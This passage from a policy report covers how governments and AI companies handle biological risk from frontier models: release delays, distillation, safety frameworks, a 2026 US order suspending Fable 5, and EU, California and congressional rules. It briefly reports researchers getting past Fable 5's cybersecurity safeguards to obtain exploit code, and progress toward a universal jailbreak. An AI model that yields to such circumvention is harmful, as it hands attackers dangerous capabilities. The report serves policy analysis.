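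SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is too pessimistic about the newest abilities, which attackers cannot get elsewhere for the first few months, but more convincing for older ones. Once an open-weight model has caught up, a closed model's safeguards mainly stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run the open one.

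### How distillation shortens the lead

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The company needs only ordinary access to the stronger model, not its weights. It skips some of the research the first developer paid for, so it catches up sooner than it could alone.

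Delaying a release can also delay rivals that distil the model, because they cannot train on its answers until they have access to it. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and a rival needs four months to match it. If the rival works independently, it will finish on 1 May either way, and a six-week delay uses up six weeks of the developer's lead. If the rival has to copy the model's answers, its four months start on release day, so the same delay pushes its finish back to mid-June. Most rivals that distil probably also do their own research, so a delay is likely to postpone their models by less than its full length.

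Blocking Fable's answers to biology questions gives rivals less to copy. Anyone who tried to collect its answers to virology research questions would get the weaker fallback model's answers instead. However, a rival could still copy skills such as reasoning and programming, which are useful in biology. The copy would also lack Fable's classifiers, which are separate systems, so the rival would have to build its own.

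Anthropic treats distillation as a greater concern for more capable models. In 2024, it dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models from distillation because they had not reached a potentially harmful level, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### What a few months can buy

Supporters of delay reply that even a short lead gives people time to prepare. A four-month lead would be long enough for some tasks. OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals in about a week, and Anthropic released a more precise biology classifier 59 days after launching Fable 5.

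Commey's formula for a defender's head start shows where the reply fails. The table shows the defenders' chance of finishing in time if attackers need an average of 1.05 years (Commey's baseline) or four months to find a substitute.

| Defence and head start | Substitute in 1.05 years | Substitute in four months |
|---|---|---|
| One-month software fix, six-week head start | 72% | 66% |
| Two-year biological defence, six-week head start | 5% | 5% |
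| Two-year biological defence, model never released | 34% | 14% |

A shorter lead over other developers barely changes the value of a six-week delay, which is high for software and low for biology. It weakens the case for withholding a model for years much more.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of training "very substantial" because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

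Anthropic has at least assigned staff to make use of its delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

A short lead doesn't help if nobody works on defences during it, or if the defences take longer than the lead lasts. The developer also can't rule out a rival catching up sooner than expected, because companies keep many unreleased models secret.

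### Can restraint spread?

One company's caution may also persuade others to be careful. Anthropic published the first policy of its kind in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic says some of them have also introduced classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons.

These precautions burden a company much less than a long delay would, yet companies have not copied the strictest parts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A policy that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

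There is less evidence that delays spread. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, its first development pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own pause in November. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to a security incident and signs that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking, not to a competitor's example.

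Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not punish the company for waiting. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a company that doesn't expect a delay to lower its share price has less reason to avoid one.

A norm among a few American companies will not help much if the developers of open-weight models ignore it. When one company drops a commitment, others can also follow. GovAI researchers worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own.

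### Does the leading model add most of the risk?

Releasing a model with a dangerous ability adds much less to what attackers can do if a model with the same ability and similar safeguards is already available. The leading developer therefore has the most reason to wait, and the availability of weaker models does not justify its release.

This argument depends on knowing which model is in the lead, which is hard to establish in biology. The best virology scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are only a few points apart, and they come from different versions of the test. Two companies could each believe the other was ahead, and then neither would wait.

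The argument also fails if the best public score rises in small steps. Suppose several companies take turns releasing a model that scores three points higher than the best one available. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little. After eight releases without any delays, the best public model scores 24 points higher than the best one did at the start.

A fixed baseline, such as the one in OpenAI's thresholds, avoids this problem. But OpenAI also considers rivals when deciding which safeguards are sufficient.

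### OpenAI's provision for careless rivals

In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company announced in April 2025 that it might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In the framework itself, OpenAI writes that if it can "rigorously confirm" such a case, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only on three conditions:

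- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced plans to develop the framework further. If OpenAI lowered the safeguard requirement, it could release a model rated High sooner.

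The public acknowledgement would be valuable because outsiders could challenge the decision. The other conditions leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. If a rival's unprotected model already gives attackers the same help, OpenAI could argue that almost any relaxation adds little risk. Its safeguards would also need to be only slightly better than a less careful rival's. For example, if OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and that rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 50% and still be more protective.

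OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's safeguards, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could let standards fall across the industry over time.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

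Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with more modest promises of its own and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards against biological misuse but no longer committed to pausing alone if it could not meet stricter standards.

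Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

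Biological risk was also part of the reasoning. Anthropic's quick tests could no longer show that this risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either, and a large laboratory trial had not settled the question. Anthropic therefore had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards alone. RAND describes its top security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". GovAI reports another reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

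Anthropic acted because it expected a dangerous situation in which one company pauses while careless rivals continue. In the July version of its policy, it still wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead. If every competitor at the same level can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, and dangerous biological capabilities would not trigger either one.

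Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, at first reacted negatively to the change. They argued that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought it gave up a powerful signal, since a real pause would have drawn far more attention than admitting in a report that risks were high. If companies cannot act alone, they wrote, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

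Williams and Freund later became more positive, partly because the old commitment already had an escape clause. From the policy's second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The two thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company would not follow in practice.

Others dispute that the old promise was so conditional. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quotes an earlier explanation of such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed", and finds it strange to read this as applying only when other companies delay too. The wording supports the critics' complaint that Anthropic let people believe its promise was firmer than it was, even though the escape clause was public.

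In June 2026 Anthropic again argued for joint action, saying that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026). It also warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A critic in *When AI builds itself*, another LessWrong discussion, asked which less cautious developers Anthropic meant. BioTIER partly answers this for biology, where the most cautious models were all Anthropic's, but it cannot show who is more careful with AI that improves itself.

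*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026, is mainly about self-improving AI. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that such AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". The Next Web reported that the organisers also cite the February decision, and that the signers range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. If the signers are right, Anthropic is one of the competitors that make it hard for others to slow down.

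The release pause that Anthropic disclosed twelve days later did not depend on a binding promise. Rivals therefore could not have relied on it in advance, so it gave them little reason to plan their own pauses.

### What withholding a model leaves untouched

Even without competitors, a developer that delays a release has to manage the model inside the company. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. An employee could misuse an unreleased model's knowledge of biology, and Anthropic notes in its policy that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its products.

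Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei has proposed a general rule of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. These waits would slow development of the next model, but staff could still use the current one for other work.

Theft is another danger, because a stolen copy would come without the company's classifiers. Delaying the release of a trained model gives thieves more time to steal it while they have no other way to get it. Delaying training protects better against theft, because the model does not exist yet. Lotz reports that Anthropic postponed its next training run mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment.

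A delay also cannot recall specialised biology software that is already public. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many of these tools are openly available, while developers safeguard others by restricting access or leaving sensitive data out of training. General-purpose agents could make the open tools easier to use, and might help people recreate some of the restricted capabilities. Holding back the best agent postpones this only until open-weight agents can do the same work. The Forum therefore also recommends protections outside the models, such as screening DNA orders, which can stop an attacker regardless of which company's model they used.

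## What part do governments play?

The US government has taken a frontier model off the market within hours, but it did so over a hacking risk, apparently using a law designed for exports. Its routine testing of new models is voluntary. The European Union can order a company to restrict or recall a model, while California can mainly penalise a company for breaking its own published rules. Three bills in Congress would let the US government block a dangerous model, but none is law.

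### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The company had told the government about the launch several times in advance and heard no objection, according to a source close to it cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day, and at least five other companies contacted senior officials.

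Early on 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both offline worldwide.

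SecureBio describes the 90 minutes as a deadline for barring foreign nationals. Axios, in a more detailed account, reports that the deadline was for withdrawing the models and that the order about foreign nationals came hours later. That order led to a worldwide shutdown because US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality.

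The concern was hacking, and none of these accounts attributes the order to biology. Amazon's method got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Officials maintained that the method unlocked dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the problem as isolated. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this method added little to the danger, but it doesn't rule out a more dangerous one.

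Talks reached an impasse on 16 June. Ten days later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models. SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls.

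### The trouble with improvising

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under this law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to control sales of computer chips to China, but it had never applied one so broadly. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress did not design these powers for publicly available AI.

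A law about weapons of mass destruction would suit a biological danger better than a hacking one. But restricting foreigners' access would be a poor way to prevent a biological attack, because a company able to check nationality could comply by cutting off a vaccine laboratory in London while an American attacker kept access. The June order stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

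Officials would also find it harder to check a warning about biology. Anthropic could give Amazon's task to other models and see whether they produced the same code, but nobody could safely run a similar check on advice about making a pathogen more dangerous. Officials would have to rely on a few experts' judgement, possibly within hours, with no agreed standard for when to act.

Secrecy made it hard to tell whether the government had treated Anthropic fairly. The company had been disputing military use of its models with the Pentagon since early in the year, and Just Security reports speculation that officials had singled it out. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached the level of Mythos. Without a published standard, outsiders could not check that explanation.

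The order also gave the government informal influence over other releases. One person familiar with the order told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would avoid a confrontation with the White House. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

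### Government testers can warn but not veto

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in these agreements. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. CAISI also tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the June dispute and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

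On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an executive order setting out a separate process. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, explains that three agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models the process would cover. Exceptional skill in biology would therefore not be enough on its own for a model to qualify. Another law firm, Pillsbury, points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic by other means.

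Under the new process, developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release. But in August the White House planned to keep the rules unpublished, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was unclear which "trusted partners" would also get early access, or whether they might include biologists and public health agencies.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for biological, chemical and hacking dangers. It is a research body inside a government department rather than a regulator, so it also depends on developers' cooperation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 even though the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of the model. In both countries, government testers can give a company a reason to wait, or warn ministers and officials, but they cannot themselves forbid a release.

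### What the law requires in Europe and California

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that frontier model developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both follow this approach, but the EU can do more when a framework fails.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its most capable general-purpose models, track serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm as one of four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess. These companies also promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send a report on it to the AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have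 signed the code, while Meta refused.

Companies do not need EU approval before releasing a model, but Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require them to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. The EU can therefore delay or remove a model over biological risk, but it would first need evidence, which it may not have until after the launch. It has much less influence over a model offered only in the United States, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was at first.

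California's law, in force since January 2026, gives the state no comparable power. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with making biological weapons. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

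A company can still violate California's law by releasing a model against its own rules. For example, if its framework promised to hold back any model that reached a certain biological threshold until the safeguards were adequate, it could not lawfully release the model sooner. But the company chooses the threshold, decides whether the model has reached it, and can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is also small for Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1 trillion in July.

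### Making biological assessments comparable

The EU's powers are useful only if the AI Office can tell which models are dangerous. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that companies have too much freedom in how they assess and report biological risk. They use different tests and baselines, pay less consistent attention to uses other than an ordinary public release, and reveal little about how they respond to worrying findings. The report makes nine recommendations, with five priorities:

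- Assess the biological risks of trusted access programmes.
- Set up monitoring after release, with procedures for escalating concerns and reporting incidents.
- Report how well safeguards work against biological misuse, including deliberate attempts to get around them.
- State in advance which response follows from each capability threshold.
- Report biological uplift in a standard format.

The recommendation on trusted access addresses a gap in testing. When a company removes some safeguards for vetted scientists, tests of the public version no longer measure the risk. The company would need to consider two risks that a virology score doesn't capture: what an approved user could do with the less restricted model, and how likely someone is to steal an account or deceive the people checking applications.

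A standard format for reporting uplift would help because companies measure it against different baselines, so two could report a "significant" gain and mean different things. If companies stated in advance how they would respond to crossing a threshold, it would also be harder for them to decide afterwards that their existing safeguards are enough. Some of GovAI's recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code, and the code would still be voluntary.

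### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers for the US government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
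|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Approval before every covered release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet federal standards |
| Main testers | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Limits on the pace of capability | No | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes them |
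| Status | Revised bill, not passed | New Senate bill, not passed | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would change release decisions most directly, because a company would have to wait for permission even if nobody had found a problem. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before it went on sale. The earlier test would cover the period when only staff can use a powerful model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to measure a model against.

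Only the SAFE AI Act addresses pace directly. Under it, CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to limit inputs such as computing power. Either limit would be hard to apply to biology, because test scores vary with how the test is set up and computing power is a poor predictor of a model's biological skill.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Anthropic has recently released a new frontier model about every 77 days, and at that pace it would release about seven more before the main rules began. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the Act became law, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as one for cases of "serious and immediate danger", and a gradual rise in biological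 capabilities might never fit that description.

The bills' prospects are uncertain. Eleven AI bills passed House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the other two bills have none, although Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

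The White House is increasing outside checks without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors can find problems but may not have the power to stop a launch.

### Should developers decide?

Developers know their models best and can repair a safeguard in days. Officials may act on weaker evidence, and a hasty decision can do a lot of harm. The June order cut customers off from both models for more than two weeks over a demonstration that Anthropic says weaker models could repeat. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that restrictions would leave the United States behind without stopping criminals, and that the government should focus on strengthening defences. That advice is less helpful in biology,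 where defences take years to build.

The main objection to letting developers decide is that they profit from a release while the public bears most of the risk. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to have the government set binding safety standards and require independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. Competition strengthens their case, since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally partly because rivals might continue. A law that applied to every company selling in the United States would remove much of that pressure, but it could not recall an open-weight model already published abroad.

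Governments may also know things about users that companies don't. In two of the five misuse cases that Anthropic reported in September, researchers sought Claude's help altering dangerous viruses. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked significant dual-use research to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". Intelligence agencies are better placed than a software company to recognise such groups, so governments could help vet users even if they left release decisions to developers.

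OpenAI has proposed a compromise in which the most capable models would have to undergo federal tests before public release, but regulators would not decide whether a company can deploy them (CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026)). Officials would learn about a danger before the public could use the model, but the company could still release the model. The compromise therefore relies on publicity, lawsuits and the company's own judgement to prevent a bad release decision.

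Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its lobbying may be inconsistent with that position. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill the company circulated to lawmakers was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

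Any testing requirement also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory CAISI tests would be effective only if the agency could keep pace with every frontier release. If five companies each released a major model every 77 days, and one team needed four weeks to test each model, the roughly 24 models a year would require 95 weeks of work, keeping two teams busy almost all the time. The government could afford this, but a single delay in testing would hold up models from several companies, including some that posed little danger.

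### SecureBio's plan for testing and access

SecureBio wants the government to prepare for a dangerous biological model before one appears. It first proposes requiring independent biological evaluations of any model the government buys or uses. Developers that submit their models to testing and address the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. Companies now often decide what outside evaluators may test, and no rule requires them to act on the results.

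Requiring tests for models the government buys is a practical place to start because it does not require a licensing system for the whole industry. But a developer could avoid the tests by not selling to the government, and publishers of free open-weight models might have little reason to take part. Protecting companies from liability could also weaken their incentive to be careful. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection, would give a company's other duties consequences. Narrower protection could cover a company that fixes the problems testers find, but not one that hides evidence or launches despite a serious warning.

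SecureBio's second proposal is to standardise the tests so that scores can be compared across models and over time. It offers its own BioTIER as one example. SecureBio has an interest in governments adopting tests like its own, though it also calls for a wider range of tools from others. Standard tests would still need regular replacement as models became too capable for them.

The third proposal is a national standard for access that would deny unverified users advanced biological capabilities by default. Companies with no such programme would then follow the approach that Anthropic and OpenAI already use. If companies accepted one another's checks, the standard could also save scientists from having to prove their identity and purpose separately to every developer. But the present programmes' main weakness is that they suit only large American institutions, and a standard with the same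 limitation would spread that weakness across the industry. SecureBio does not say who should declare that a model has become dangerous or what should happen next, and officials had to improvise those decisions in June.
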